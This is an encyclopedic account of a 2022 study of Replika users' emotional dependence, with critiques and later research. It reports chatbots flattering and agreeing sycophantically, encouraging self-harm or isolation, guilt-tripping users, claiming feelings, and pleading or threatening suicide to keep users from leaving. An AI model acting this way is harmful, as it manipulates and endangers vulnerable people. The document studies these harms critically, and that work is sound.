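# Laestadius et al.'s 2022 study of emotional dependence on the Replika chatbot

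## Replika and how the study was made

In *Too human and not human enough* (2022), Laestadius, Bishop and three colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee examined what Replika users wrote about their mental health. Replika is a companion chatbot (a "social chatbot" in the paper), which is software that plays the part of a friend, partner or confidant. They analysed 582 posts from r/Replika, a public Reddit community for Replika users. They concluded that some users had become emotionally dependent on the chatbot, meaning that they were excessively attached to it and wanted to keep using it even when it distressed them. The study is qualitative, so it describes patterns in the posts but does not measure how common they are among Replika's users.

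The paper came out online in December 2022 in the journal *New Media & Society*. It did not appear in a numbered issue until October 2024 (volume 26, number 10, pages 5923 to 5941), so it is also cited as Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2024). Linnea Laestadius works on public health policy, Celeste Campos-Castillo is a sociologist, and the other three authors were students.

### The app from 2017 to 2021

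Replika grew out of a memorial chatbot that Eugenia Kuyda, co-founder of the start-up Luka, built from a close friend's messages after he died in a road accident in 2015. Strangers began asking her for similar bots. According to Futurism's *Your New Best Friend*, an early report on the app, people who tried the first versions wanted someone to confide in more than they wanted a digital double. Luka's engineers changed course and wrote scripts to draw people out, with some techniques borrowed from pickup artists' manuals and from stage magicians' "cold reading". Luka opened Replika by invitation in March 2017 and to everyone on 1 November. The earliest posts in the study date from June 2017, so their writers were presumably invited users or people on the waiting list.

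Luka sold the app as a friend, with the slogan "an AI companion who cares". By 2022, Luka was using its App Store listing to promise a friend "with no judgment, drama, or social anxiety involved" and to assure people going through depression or anxiety that Replika "genuinely cares about you". Kuyda insisted to Futurism that Replika was a friend and not a therapist, but the app had therapeutic tools from early on. It suggested relaxation exercises to users who seemed distressed, and gave users a link or number for a crisis line when they used certain words about suicide. By 2022 it offered "coaching" on grief, body image and difficult emotions. In a later blog post on safety, Replika's team described help scripts, written with cognitive behavioural therapists, that start when a user presses a button or types a message on a related subject.

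Users could also act out scenes with the chatbot by typing an asterisk and describing an action, such as a kiss, as the researcher Marita Skjuve explained in *Could a chatbot be your friend or romantic partner?*, an article from SINTEF, the Norwegian institute where she works. In *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, a 2023 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kuyda said that Luka had not planned for romance and that its first reaction, around 2018, was to disallow it. She said the company then allowed it after hearing from users who had disabilities or had lost a partner. Luka introduced a paid subscription, Replika Pro, after spring 2019 and moved many free features into it in late 2020.

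Replika's software changed a good deal over these four years. Kuyda told The Cognitive Revolution that the product was once 90% scripts and retrieval (choosing from a stock of ready-made replies) and 10% text-generating AI. Laestadius and colleagues describe Replika as running on scripts and Luka's own GPT-3 language model, but GPT-3 belonged to OpenAI. Fedorenko, a member of Replika's staff, described the changes in a 2021 talk, *Как мы отказались от OpenAI API* ("How we gave up the OpenAI API"). Replika joined the trial of OpenAI's paid service in 2020, then replaced GPT-3 with its own version of the older and smaller GPT-2. Its engineers trained that model further on Twitter conversations and on GPT-3 replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up.

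The Replika team measured the chatbot's performance by the share of its replies that users upvoted. This affected how the chatbot behaved, since people tend to upvote what pleases them. The team later acknowledged that training on upvotes can make the model agree too readily with what users say. Replika might also agree with a user who wrote "I'm not good enough", but the team gave a separate reason for that. They said the model takes the words literally and doesn't recognize that the user wants comfort.

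### What earlier research had found

The first studies of Replika reported mostly benefits. For *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts* (2020), Ta, Griffith and colleagues downloaded 4,434 Google Play reviews of the app and kept the 1,854 that mentioned some form of social support. Of these, 77% described companionship and 45% emotional support, such as feeling cared for. Only 5.4% described bad experiences, chiefly that Replika was eerily human or sent messages that made no sense. The team then surveyed 66 users in spring 2019. Bad experiences did not come up as a theme in the survey, though 23 of the 66 users said Replika had no impact on their lives or were unsure whether it had.

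That 5.4% is easy to misread because a review had to mention support to be included, so Ta and colleagues would have excluded one that only complained. The survey answers they analysed came from two questions, the first of which was what people liked about their Replika.

Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues (2021), in *My Chatbot Companion*, interviewed 18 people who had already formed a friendship with Replika. The participants found the relationship rewarding and thought it had improved their wellbeing, largely because the chatbot seemed accepting and did not judge them. Some also felt there was a stigma attached to it. But one participant told Skjuve, "I could never bring myself to delete it", and in the SINTEF article Skjuve worried about the power a company holds over people who feel this way, since it can change or withdraw the chatbot.

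Laestadius and colleagues point out that both studies gathered their data in spring 2019, before Luka made the app more immersive and launched the Pro tier, so the early results might simply describe a milder product. The date is slightly off for the app-store reviews, which Ta and colleagues began analysing in autumn 2018.

Xie and Pentina gave a more direct warning in 2022, in *Attachment Theory as a Framework to Understand Relationships with Social Chatbots*. Attachment theory began as an account of why frightened children seek out a caregiver, and psychologists later extended it to adult couples. Xie and Pentina interviewed 14 Replika users to see whether the theory also fitted them. Nine reported some attachment, and four of the nine called themselves deeply attached or even addicted. One man showed signs of addiction and said the hours he spent with his chatbot had harmed the rest of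 his life. They called their work a pilot and asked for research on vulnerable users, but did not trace how attachment turns into harm.

Twelve of those 14 people came from Replika's Reddit community, where the Wisconsin team later gathered its material too, so the two studies are not fully independent. Laestadius and colleagues asked, "How does Replika use shape mental health and are there risks from use?"

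### Collecting the posts

Reddit suited the question because people there write under pseudonyms about things they might not tell an interviewer. The r/Replika community had 36,800 members in late 2021. On 14 April 2021 the team searched Pushshift, an archive of nearly everything published on Reddit since 2007, for every r/Replika post containing at least one word from a list.

The list had eleven groups. One held general terms such as "mental illness", "therapist" and "therapy". The others covered depression (together with bipolar disorder and mania), loneliness, suicidality, anxiety, autism, post-traumatic stress disorder, obsessive compulsive disorder, schizophrenia, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and self-injury. The team prioritized conditions that carry a higher risk of suicide or self-harm. It also included disguised spellings that replace letters with symbols.

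The search returned 742 posts. The researchers removed three duplicates and three posts whose writers had deleted the text, leaving 736. They loaded these into MAXQDA, a program for labelling text, along with usernames, dates and embedded images. Many posts contained little more than a screenshot. For those, the researchers checked whether the poster had explained the image in a comment and, if so, added the comment to the post.

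The researchers read the 736 posts and removed 154 that had nothing to do with mental health. That is about a fifth, which is unsurprising given search terms as broad as "alone", "cutting" and "od". The remaining sample was 582 posts by 500 usernames, from June 2017 to April 2021.

### Coding

The study used grounded theory, in which researchers develop a concept by repeatedly labelling and comparing their material instead of testing a hypothesis set beforehand. Laestadius and colleagues followed the sociologist Kathy Charmaz's version of the method. Three of the five researchers coded the material, after each had installed Replika to get to know it.

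Laestadius and Bishop began by open coding 90 posts, which meant going through them incident by incident and giving each incident a short label, or code, for what was happening. From these labels they developed broader "focused" codes, eventually more than 70. Most contain a verb in -ing, such as "Missing Replika" or "Replika making threats", a common practice in grounded theory that keeps attention on what people do and undergo. Bishop then applied the focused codes to the whole sample by constant comparison, checking each new passage against those already given a code and revising the code when the passages did not belong together.

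Before each weekly meeting, Laestadius and Michael Gonzalez independently coded another 20 of the posts that Bishop had coded, and the three then argued over the differences until they agreed. When a definition changed, Bishop went back and recoded. The team used written memos to group the codes into larger categories and finally under a single core category, emotional dependence. They had begun with the broader aim of understanding how Replika supports or fails to support people struggling with their mental health. They adopted the concept of dependence later, because so many of the codes concerned harm.

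The researchers published only summaries, paraphrases and fragments of a few words from the posts, because anyone can search for a sentence quoted from Reddit and find the account that posted it. These posts were about suicide, self-harm and psychiatric illness. This approach protects the posters, but it also means that nobody outside the team can check a code against the passage it labels.

### What the counts can and cannot show

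Laestadius and colleagues found negative or potentially harmful experiences in 218 of the 582 posts (37%) and positive ones in 144 (25%).

Some posts described both good and bad experiences, but the authors do not report how many. The number describing neither would be 220 if the two groups did not overlap, and 364 if every positive post was also a negative one. So between 38% and 63% of the sample touched on mental health without reporting either kind of experience.

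The researchers searched for posts containing words related to distress, so the 37% is not the share of Replika users who come to harm. A contented user who wrote about an imaginary dinner date without using any of the listed words would not be in the sample. The search also found happy posts, such as "it helps with my anxiety", but it overrepresented people who were already unwell or lonely, many of whom had turned to Replika for that reason.

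The posters were also self-selected. The r/Replika subreddit had 36,800 members, while the app had more than 10 million users in 2022. Only some of the subreddit's members write posts, and they do so when something has moved them. Distraught posts became more frequent after each large software update, so the balance of 218 to 144 depends partly on Luka's updates in those years.

The data also don't show how most posters changed over time. The 582 posts came from 500 usernames, so at least 418 usernames appear only once, with no record of how those people were before they installed Replika or a month after they wrote. If a poster was depressed and attached to the chatbot, using it might have led to the depression, or the depression might have led to the attachment. Laestadius and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that it kept them from modelling dependence as a process with stages.

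Many of the most alarming posts included screenshots of what Replika had supposedly written. A reader of Reddit cannot see the hours of conversation before a screenshot or rule out that the image was edited. Users can also steer the chatbot, and several of the people Xie and Pentina interviewed had deliberately trained theirs to give the answers they liked. The screenshots may still be genuine, and someone who leads a chatbot into endorsing self-harm has still received the endorsement. But the screenshots are poor evidence of how often Replika produced such replies unprompted.

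Laestadius et al. acknowledge several limits. Social media users change their slang to get around moderation, so the researchers may have missed newer phrases such as "unalive myself". The findings apply only to what people posted on r/Replika, and those people's experiences may differ from the average user's. Because the accounts are anonymous, the researchers could report little about the posters' age, sex or diagnosis. They call for larger samples from several platforms to establish how common the harms and benefits are. Measuring the average effect of using a companion chatbot would also require later studies with a different design.

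The study also has limitations that Laestadius et al. do not mention. The list of search terms has no word for dependence, such as "addicted" or "attached", so a post about dependence would turn up only if it also contained a listed term. As printed, the list includes eight disguised spellings of "self-harm" but not the ordinary one. The search covered posts but not the discussions beneath them. One person coded most of the material, and the paper gives no figure for how often the coders disagreed before they talked. The analysis also groups four years of posts together, although a user in 2018 was talking mostly to scripts and a user in early 2021 to a large language model.

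The most important gap may be that Laestadius and colleagues never report how many of the 582 posts showed emotional dependence. They write of "some", "several" or "multiple" users, which is ordinary practice in grounded theory. The figure of 218 can't be used as that count, because a person can have a bad experience with a chatbot without depending on it.

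## How users came to depend on Replika

Laestadius and colleagues took the term "emotional dependence" from psychologists who study couples. They drew on Camarillo and colleagues (2020), who tested a questionnaire about dependence on a partner, and Arbinaga and colleagues (2021), who studied jealousy and violence in adolescents' relationships. In this research, emotionally dependent people have an excessive and dysfunctional attachment to a partner that continues even though they see the relationship as bad for them. They tend to be insecurely attached and to want a lot of attention and affection. Psychologists have also linked emotional dependence to depression, anxiety, obsessive thinking and an inability to tolerate loneliness.

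The authors kept both halves of this definition, the excessive attachment and the persistence, when they applied the term to Replika.

People who depend on social media or the internet also keep using it despite harm, and earlier research had found that technology dependence and emotional dependence tend to occur together. Laestadius et al. still distinguish dependence on Replika from dependence on an app, because people who compulsively check Instagram don't worry that the app is lonely. People who depend on a partner put the partner's needs first and want to be the centre of the partner's attention, and some Replika users wrote about the chatbot this way. If Laestadius et al. are right, treatment should resemble help for someone in a bad relationship more than help with reducing screen time. It would also have to account for messages from the chatbot urging the user not to leave.

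### Needs, support and a chatbot that seemed to need them

According to Laestadius and colleagues, users came to depend on Replika because they needed support, the chatbot gave them some, and it seemed to them to be sentient and to need support in return.

Posters said they had turned to Replika because of loneliness, anxiety, depression or suicidal thoughts, and after January 2020 some cited the pandemic. Some had nobody else to rely on. Others were disappointed in a past or current partner, or described Replika as their first relationship.

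Multiple users who had been suicidal said that talking to Replika helped them significantly, and one called it a "lifeline". Users valued its company, including the role-play, and few credited its therapy tools. One user said that going on an imaginary hike and having dinner with their Replika made them feel valued in an otherwise "miserable" life. Another felt so alone that "hugging" the chatbot made them feel loved. This comfort is essential to the argument because users could easily have abandoned an app that gave them none. One depressed and lonely user became so attached that they paid for the Pro subscription as a "support system".

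Replika also presented itself as having troubles of its own. It told users about its family, past relationships and health, and asked them for support. It called itself "real" and "alive", and when users asked if it was sentient, it gave answers such as "I might be". Users often reported that it said it had felt lonely and missed them while they were away. One user wrote that they and their Replika helped each other "get through the day".

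For contrast, Laestadius et al. cite Croes and Antheunis (2021), who followed people using an older chatbot called Mitsuku and found that they didn't become friends with it. They found it predictable, it had no shared history with them, and it neither confided in them nor encouraged them to open up. This fits the idea that a backstory and apparent feelings strengthen the bond. But Mitsuku and Replika differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show how much Replika's seeming to need its users contributed.

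### Role-taking

Laestadius et al.'s main evidence that users' dependence on Replika was more than technology dependence is role-taking, which means adopting a partner's supposed point of view when considering one's own wishes. In their clearest example, a user worried about becoming "addicted" to Replika, as people do with other technology, but in the same post described the Replika as loving and always wanting their attention. The user felt guilty about not talking to her enough and imagined her sitting by her phone, waiting for them.

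A chatbot can't sit beside a phone, so the user had imagined the scene from what they took to be Replika's point of view. According to Laestadius et al., people return to the app because talking to Replika feels good, but also because of this kind of guilt, since they would feel bad if they thought they had hurt it.

Guilt also made leaving harder. One user asked whether it was unethical to delete a Replika, since it could feel love and loneliness. Another told their Replika that they planned to delete it, and it "began to cry". The user deleted it anyway and asked the subreddit how to cope with the guilt.

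Some psychologists doubt that a chatbot can draw people into this kind of mutual care. In *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) compared chatbots with findings from decades of research on close relationships. They argued that chatbots make only superficial requests and have no tangible needs, so users miss the benefits of making sacrifices for a partner. Laestadius and colleagues agree that Replika has no needs, but think users could get satisfaction from meeting the needs it expressed.

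The two positions are compatible if a user can make a real sacrifice for an imaginary need. Someone who gives up an evening to comfort a chatbot has lost the evening, even though the chatbot is no better off. Smith and colleagues asked what good such a relationship could do, and the Replika posts suggest that it can bring some of the burdens of caring for a partner even though no one else benefits.

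### Knowing it was a machine

Several posters said they sometimes forgot that Replika was not human, and others sincerely asked whether it was sentient. But many knew it was a chatbot and still felt the bond was real. One wrote that "she's not real" but also that the two of them "really" loved each other.

Laestadius and colleagues partly explain this through research on "computers as social actors", which they trace to Nass and Moon (2000). According to this research, people apply social habits to computers even when they know they are machines. Users of the therapy chatbot Woebot, for example, often spoke of it as they would of a person, although its makers had chosen the name to stress that it was not one.

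This can't be the whole explanation, because people bring the same social habits to computers that nobody becomes dependent on. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, a later paper on companion chatbots, warns against equating perceived human-likeness or satisfying conversation with a loss of control over use. Laestadius et al. also give weight to users' own traits and to Luka's design choices. Replika went well beyond triggering social habits by explicitly claiming to have feelings.

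The study also uses "role-taking" to cover two different states of mind. A user who thinks deletion might kill a creature that feels lonely could change their mind with better information, but a user who says "she's not real" and loves her anyway already has that information. The study sometimes describes users as believing that Replika needed them and sometimes as feeling this despite knowing better, without separating the two groups. This difference underlies a later dispute over whether reminding users that a chatbot is not human does any good.

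Later evidence suggests that treating a chatbot as a person is common. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Replika and Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. They had first removed purely storytelling conversations. In 58 of the 114, users treated the chatbot as a companion with experiences of its own. But one of these users asked to hear about the chatbot's "life as a spy", which could easily be play, so the figure doesn't show how many people believed what the chatbot said about itself.

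### How much is true by definition

Part of the study's argument is circular. Laestadius and colleagues conclude that emotional dependence leads to harm, but by their definition a person is dependent only if they want to continue despite dissatisfaction or harm. This is like defining problem gamblers as people who keep betting after heavy losses and then reporting that problem gamblers lose money. They also use some evidence twice, treating users' distress over changes in their Replika both as typical of dependence and as a harm that dependence had caused.

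This objection applies to only part of the argument. The definition doesn't imply that dependent users will feel guilty towards the chatbot or worry about its welfare. The posts could have described people who were hooked on Replika as others are hooked on a game, but some did not. The definition also doesn't settle whether the same bad reply hurts a dependent user more than a casual one. Laestadius et al. think it does, and they point out that some users laughed at replies that distressed others. This is plausible, but they relied on a selection of posts and didn't first sort users by dependence and then compare the two groups' reactions.

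A proper test would measure attachment without asking about harm, and then check who was harmed. Nguyen and colleagues took a step towards this by coding the two separately. They listed 14 behaviours that might indicate emotional overreliance, such as deferring to the chatbot's judgment or claiming that nobody else could meet one's needs. They separately listed 35 harms, and counted a harm only if the conversation linked it to the chatbot. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%), but harm appeared in only 12 (10.5%).

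This is some evidence that people can lean on a chatbot without being harmed. The gap between the two figures is partly due to the broad list of behaviours, which includes telling the chatbot about one's private life. Seeking comfort from the chatbot, which is closer to what the Replika study describes, appeared in 16 conversations. The researchers also couldn't see harm that users never mentioned to the chatbot. Some circularity remains, because "dependency" is on the list of harms and was the second most frequent one recorded.

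*AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link*, a study of social anxiety and resilience, warns that a high score on its dependence questionnaire should not automatically count as addiction or harm.

### Which came first

Laestadius and colleagues decided against a process model, but they still describe a tentative order of events. They write that a lack of human support, together with Replika's imitation of a supportive person, "appeared to push users into" excessive attachment, and that users were at risk of harm "once" they had become dependent.

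In Laestadius et al.'s 2022 study, lonely users generally said they had sought out Replika because they were already lonely, and did not say that it had made them lonely. This counts against the simplest version of the fear that chatbots isolate people. Some users said Replika had improved their social skills with humans, while others worried about what would happen to their Replika if they found a human partner.

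But these are people's own accounts, given after they had become attached, and someone who was lonely at the start can still become lonelier. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes Dong and colleagues' meta-analysis of 21 papers, which found that loneliness and chatbot use were linked in both directions. It is safest to read the three elements as conditions that often appeared together in the posts. The Replika study has no comparison group of people who had the same needs and the same chatbot but never became dependent, so it can't show that the combination is enough to cause dependence.

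### Dependence as a lack of alternatives

Campos-Castillo, Kang and Laestadius (2026), two of whom worked on the 2022 study, wrote in *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction* that the earlier data could show little about what causes dependence. They proposed an explanation from power-dependence theory, a sociological theory about how people get what they need from one another.

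In this theory, a person depends more on someone for a resource when they have fewer other sources of it, and that dependence gives the provider power. In the paper's example, a person who would rather stay at home goes to a concert because a friend asks. The fewer other friends this person has, the harder it is to refuse. Replika provides companionship, so a user with nobody else to provide it depends heavily on Replika.

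The theory also offers a different reason for role-taking, which is that people with less power in a relationship are more inclined to take the other side's perspective. A user might therefore attend to Replika's supposed feelings partly because they depend on it. The 2022 study attributed role-taking more to what Replika said about itself.

Campos-Castillo and colleagues treat dependence as a continuum, not harmful in itself but a problem past some threshold. They suggest placing the threshold where users find it hard to stop despite harm. This makes the threshold circular again, but the rest of the theory avoids the circularity. Researchers can count a person's other sources of companionship without asking whether the chatbot has hurt them, and then check whether people with fewer sources are more dependent. A possible remedy, based on the theory, is to design chatbots that teach users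 how to make friends or refer them to local groups.

The paper contains no new data, and much of its support comes from the 2022 study. Counting a user's alternatives to Replika may also be difficult. Several posters preferred Replika to humans because it listened and did not judge, and someone like that could have many friends but no substitute for what Replika gave them.

### Attachment, addiction or neither

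In a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, a team led by the clinical psychologist Onour Impram and Attila Szabo assessed 12 studies of robots and chatbots against strict psychological definitions. They concluded that none of the studies established true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Dolan (2026) reported on the review in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*.

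In the strict sense, a person is attached to someone when they want to stay close to them, turn to them in distress, use them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffer when separated from them. Problematic use involves losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out the rest of life, or continuing despite conflict and harm. The reviewers' evidence is limited because the original search records had not survived and the 12 studies are not exhaustive.

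The Replika posts only partly meet these standards. Users turned to Replika in distress, missed it when they were away from it and grieved when it changed. Far fewer posts describe using it as a secure base, though those from users who said it had improved their social skills come close. Each of these examples may come from a different anonymous poster, so the study doesn't show all four parts in any one person. As for addiction, Laestadius and colleagues give many examples of people who kept using Replika despite distress, but few of it crowding out work, sleep or friends. They did not diagnose anyone, and their claim that some users had an excessive attachment they did not want to give up is weaker than a claim of addiction.

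Later researchers have often blurred these terms. One study covered in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, defines addiction to generative AI as excessive attachment combined with difficulty stopping. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* finds that some dependence scales may mix emotional dependence with reliance on a chatbot for practical tasks. Such a scale could give the same high score to a programmer who can't work without ChatGPT and a lonely person who can't sleep without saying goodnight to a Replika. The review also finds that other scales measure strong attachment but no signs of dependence.

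## How dependence led to harm

Laestadius et al. traced the harm in the posts to Replika's bad responses to people who needed help, its emotional demands on users, and Luka's changes to the chatbot. They argue that dependent users found it much harder than casual users to put the phone away when they ran into these problems, because they relied on Replika for comfort and dreaded losing it.

### Bad responses to users in need

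Users regularly told Replika about their mental health and often felt better for it, but some of its replies were careless. It called one user in a crisis "boring", and it changed the subject while another was explaining their worries. Users also posted screenshots of dangerous replies in which Replika encouraged suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or violence, sometimes just by agreeing when a user asked whether hurting themselves was a good idea.

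Replika also treated some people as unwell when they felt fine. One user complained that it was trying to "gaslight" them into thinking they had anxiety or depression.

Some users found even the worst replies funny. Laestadius et al. think the same replies hurt dependent users because those users had counted on Replika for support. Their main example is a user who was about to self-harm, had no "real people" to talk to and "needed" Replika to help, but found that it was making things worse. This example shows isolation at least as clearly as attachment. A new user who wasn't yet attached to Replika but had nobody else to turn to might have been hurt just as badly.

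A user who had been looking for a girlfriend wrote that their Replika kept switching from affection to bizarre threats, such as stealing their soul. It then said it no longer loved them and was talking to other people. The user was distressed by what looked like the end of a relationship, whereas a casual user could have dismissed the messages as a glitch.

Companion apps still fail vulnerable users, though an audit suggests that they now do so mostly by being too agreeable. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested Replika with nine characters played by a language model. Eight had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder or an eating disorder, and the ninth was an "incel", a member of an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them. Each character chatted with Replika about everyday life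 for about 40 exchanges, to give the app some history with them, and then brought up risky subjects. The test covered 25 scenarios and 1,674 exchanges. They used another language model, GPT-5, to judge whether each of Replika's replies was harmful.

A later study judged 15.2% of Replika's replies harmful, rising to between 44% and 62% in the scenarios about eating disorders. The scenarios about anxiety produced no harmful replies. Neither did the one about active suicidal thoughts, which is an improvement on the replies shown in the 2022 study's screenshots. When the researchers repeated the test on Character.AI, 35.7% of replies were harmful.

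Nearly all the harmful replies sounded kind. About 91% of Replika's replies supported or echoed the user, and only 1.4% refused something or set a limit. When a character said they planned to do something dangerous, 71.8% of the supportive replies were harmful. Replika also told a depressed character who was withdrawing from other people, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." That reply encourages the isolation that Laestadius et al. linked to dependence.

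The 15.2% is a rough figure, and it doesn't describe ordinary use, because Juneja and Lomidze designed the scenarios to provoke bad replies. GPT-5's verdicts matched a human's in 86.8% of the 250 exchanges they checked. That is only slightly better than the 85% or so that a judge would have scored by calling every reply harmless, if the checked exchanges had the same share of harmful replies as the rest. The percentages for the scenarios written for a particular condition suggest that each rests on at most about 32 replies, so the zero for active suicidal thoughts is only weak reassurance.

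Real conversations look less alarming. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 47 conversations donated by Replika users, along with others from Character.AI and GPT-4.1. When users were distressed, Replika mostly asked follow-up questions and offered warmth. It also agreed less often with the beliefs of users who were more depressed, anxious and lonely. But this last comparison included few people, and the donors chose what to share. Chu and colleagues also classified the replies by type without judging whether they did harm.

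### A chatbot with demands of its own

Replika's apparent need for its users made them feel valued, but it could also wear them out. Users called the chatbot "clingy", "dependent" and "toxic", and some compared it to an abusive partner. Some Replikas said they had depression or anxiety. One told its user that it was empty inside and didn't understand the point of living, and the user did everything they could to "let her know she is loved". Other Replikas said they wanted to kill themselves or acted out self-harm.

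Users often blamed themselves when their Replika seemed unwell. They thought it mirrored whatever they showed it, so those with mental health conditions worried they had made it ill. One felt "extreme guilt" about "raising" a depressed Replika but could not delete it because it was their best friend. If they were right about the mirroring, users who were already depressed were the most likely to end up looking after a depressed chatbot.

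A chatbot can't physically hurt itself, so a casual user could ignore a threat of self-harm or delete the app. But dependent users had taken on what they believed was Replika's point of view, and some put its wellbeing above their own. They also wanted their caring companion back, and ignoring its distress would not achieve that.

Companion apps still make such demands, often just as the user tries to leave. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user in 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. In each conversation, the model chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye. The researchers read the replies and found emotional manipulation in 37.4% of those from five of the apps. For Replika, one of the five, the figure was 31%. The sixth app, a wellness chatbot called Flourish, produced no manipulative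 replies.

In about a fifth of the manipulative replies, the chatbot implied that being left would hurt it, which is closest to what Replika users had described. In others, the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon, or hinted at a secret or a selfie that the user would miss.

De Freitas and his colleagues then tested these tactics on 1,161 adults, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and said goodbye. People sent an average of 0.23 more messages after a polite farewell, 0.93 after the chatbot said it existed solely for them and begged them not to leave, and 3.60 after it said there was one more thing it wanted to tell them. The begging drew replies by making people angry rather than guilty, though many of those who replied were polite. In a separate experiment, people who read the same plea were more inclined to stop using the app than those who read a neutral goodbye.

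Laestadius et al. would expect casual users to react this way. The participants had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes, so the experiment can't show how the same plea affects someone who has loved a chatbot for a year.

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, came closer to that situation by interviewing 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with chatbots as young adults. Most also shared parts of their chats. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved him, even though she repeatedly swore that she did, and she came to think that such a companion might need company more than its user did. A man told ChatGPT, which isn't sold as a companion, that he was tired of studying. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better.

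Another woman tried to break up with a character on Character.AI, and it threatened to kill itself. A user had modelled the character on someone with a mental illness in a book, so the threat may have come more from the role than from the company's design. It still scared her, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship. Sixteen people can't show how common any of this is, but the 2022 study's descriptions clearly apply to more than an early version of Replika.

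Knowing that the chatbot is artificial does not seem to help much either. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had judged likely to be written by teenagers. They found guilt, obligation and grief even among users who knew they were talking to a machine.

### Changes made by the company

Dependent users were attached to one particular Replika and felt they had developed its personality together with it. They thought of it as separate from the software that Luka ran, so a change to the software could seem like an attack on a friend.

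Replika's therapy scripts sometimes harmed users. One user, who had been lonely before installing the app, wrote that the move towards more scripts had taken away a "friend" who made them feel less alone. Another, who had a mental illness, found the therapy tool insensitive and wanted Luka to put it in a separate bot.

One user didn't know that a software update had changed the chatbot and concluded that "even their Replika" hated them, until they read on the subreddit that other people's Replikas had changed too.

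The worst disruption came in late 2020, when Luka moved many free features into the paid Pro tier. Users who had become dependent on their Replika wrote that they had lost a friend or partner. Several were struggling because they could not afford Pro, and some mentioned self-harm or suicide. One wrote of crying at bedtime because the only friend they had trusted to stay was gone. Some posters defended Luka's need to make money, but more described serious harm to their mental health. Others asked why the company would do this to lonely and mentally ill people during a pandemic, and one accused the developers of "lobotomizing" their friends.

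De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, dismissed such evidence as anecdotal, partly because people who were already unwell might be more likely to use Replika. To get around this, they studied a later change that affected users all at once. The change came almost two years after the last post in the 2022 study's sample and about six weeks after that study came out, so the study does not cover it.

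On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, Replika's developer, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Luka responded by removing erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users worldwide. Replikas that had flirted with their users now replied "let's change the subject". Users wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before February go back to their original Replikas.

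De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. The share of posts mentioning mental health problems rose fivefold after the change, from 4 of 3,072 to 63 of 9,721, but remained under 1%. Negative posts increased much more than they had at the same time in 2022 or after another Replika update that June, so neither the season nor updates in general can explain the reaction.

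The published version of the study covered 54,861 posts about Replika and ChatGPT, according to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) in the *Harvard Gazette*. The share of negative posts about Replika rose from 13% to 38%. For ChatGPT, it rose from 20% to 33% after August 2025, when OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which users found colder.

The posts from before and after Luka's change are better evidence than the paywall posts, because the timing was set by a regulator's order rather than by users' mental health. But four times as many posts appeared each day after the change, so many of the later writers may have been different people. Some were also angry customers. Only 3 posts mentioned refunds before the change, compared with 321 afterwards.

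To support their case, the researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Those who imagined their companion becoming cold and uninterested scored 51 out of 100 for mourning, against 8 for those who imagined no change. In another experiment, participants also expected to mourn when the update gave the companion new abilities but meant that it was in love with hundreds of other users. Participants were predicting their feelings, and might feel differently if the update actually happened.

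None of this directly tests whether dependence made the loss worse. The nearest evidence is a supplementary study which found that people mourned a changed companion more if they had invested more in the app, as measured by their subscriptions. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of companions that had changed or disappeared. It found that users' distress resembled that of a break-up, but called this conclusion preliminary.

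### Too human and not human enough

The paper's title refers to all three kinds of harm. Replika was "too human" because it was demanding and emotional. It was "not human enough" because it gave inappropriate responses and because its developer could change its personality overnight and charge for the old one. Human friends can also be needy or say the wrong thing in a crisis, but no one has that kind of control over their personalities.

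Laestadius et al. thought that a better language model could stop Replika from encouraging suicide, and noted that a chatbot doesn't have to be demanding because it has no needs. They were less sure that a developer could remove the risk of dependence without losing the benefits, since both seemed to come from Replika's imitation of a person. Mitsuku, a more predictable chatbot that people did not befriend, seemed to have neither the risk nor the benefits.

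Replika's neediness looks easiest to remove. The chatbot Flourish never manipulated users who said goodbye, so a chatbot can let people leave. That doesn't prove that Flourish comforts people as well as Replika does, and some Replika users felt valued because they thought it needed them. But a chatbot can say that it enjoyed a conversation without begging the user to stay, and users would probably lose no support if it never threatened suicide.

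Developers could also prevent many of the bad responses by having Replika redirect the conversation or set limits more often. In Juneja and Lomidze's audit, its replies were almost never harmful when it did either. But it would then sometimes have to disagree with users, many of whom liked it because it didn't judge them. A good friend would also object to a plan to self-harm, so Replika might lose little of its appeal if it objected only when someone was at risk. These objections could still go wrong, as the therapy scripts did for some users, who felt that the scripts had replaced a friend with a clumsy therapist.

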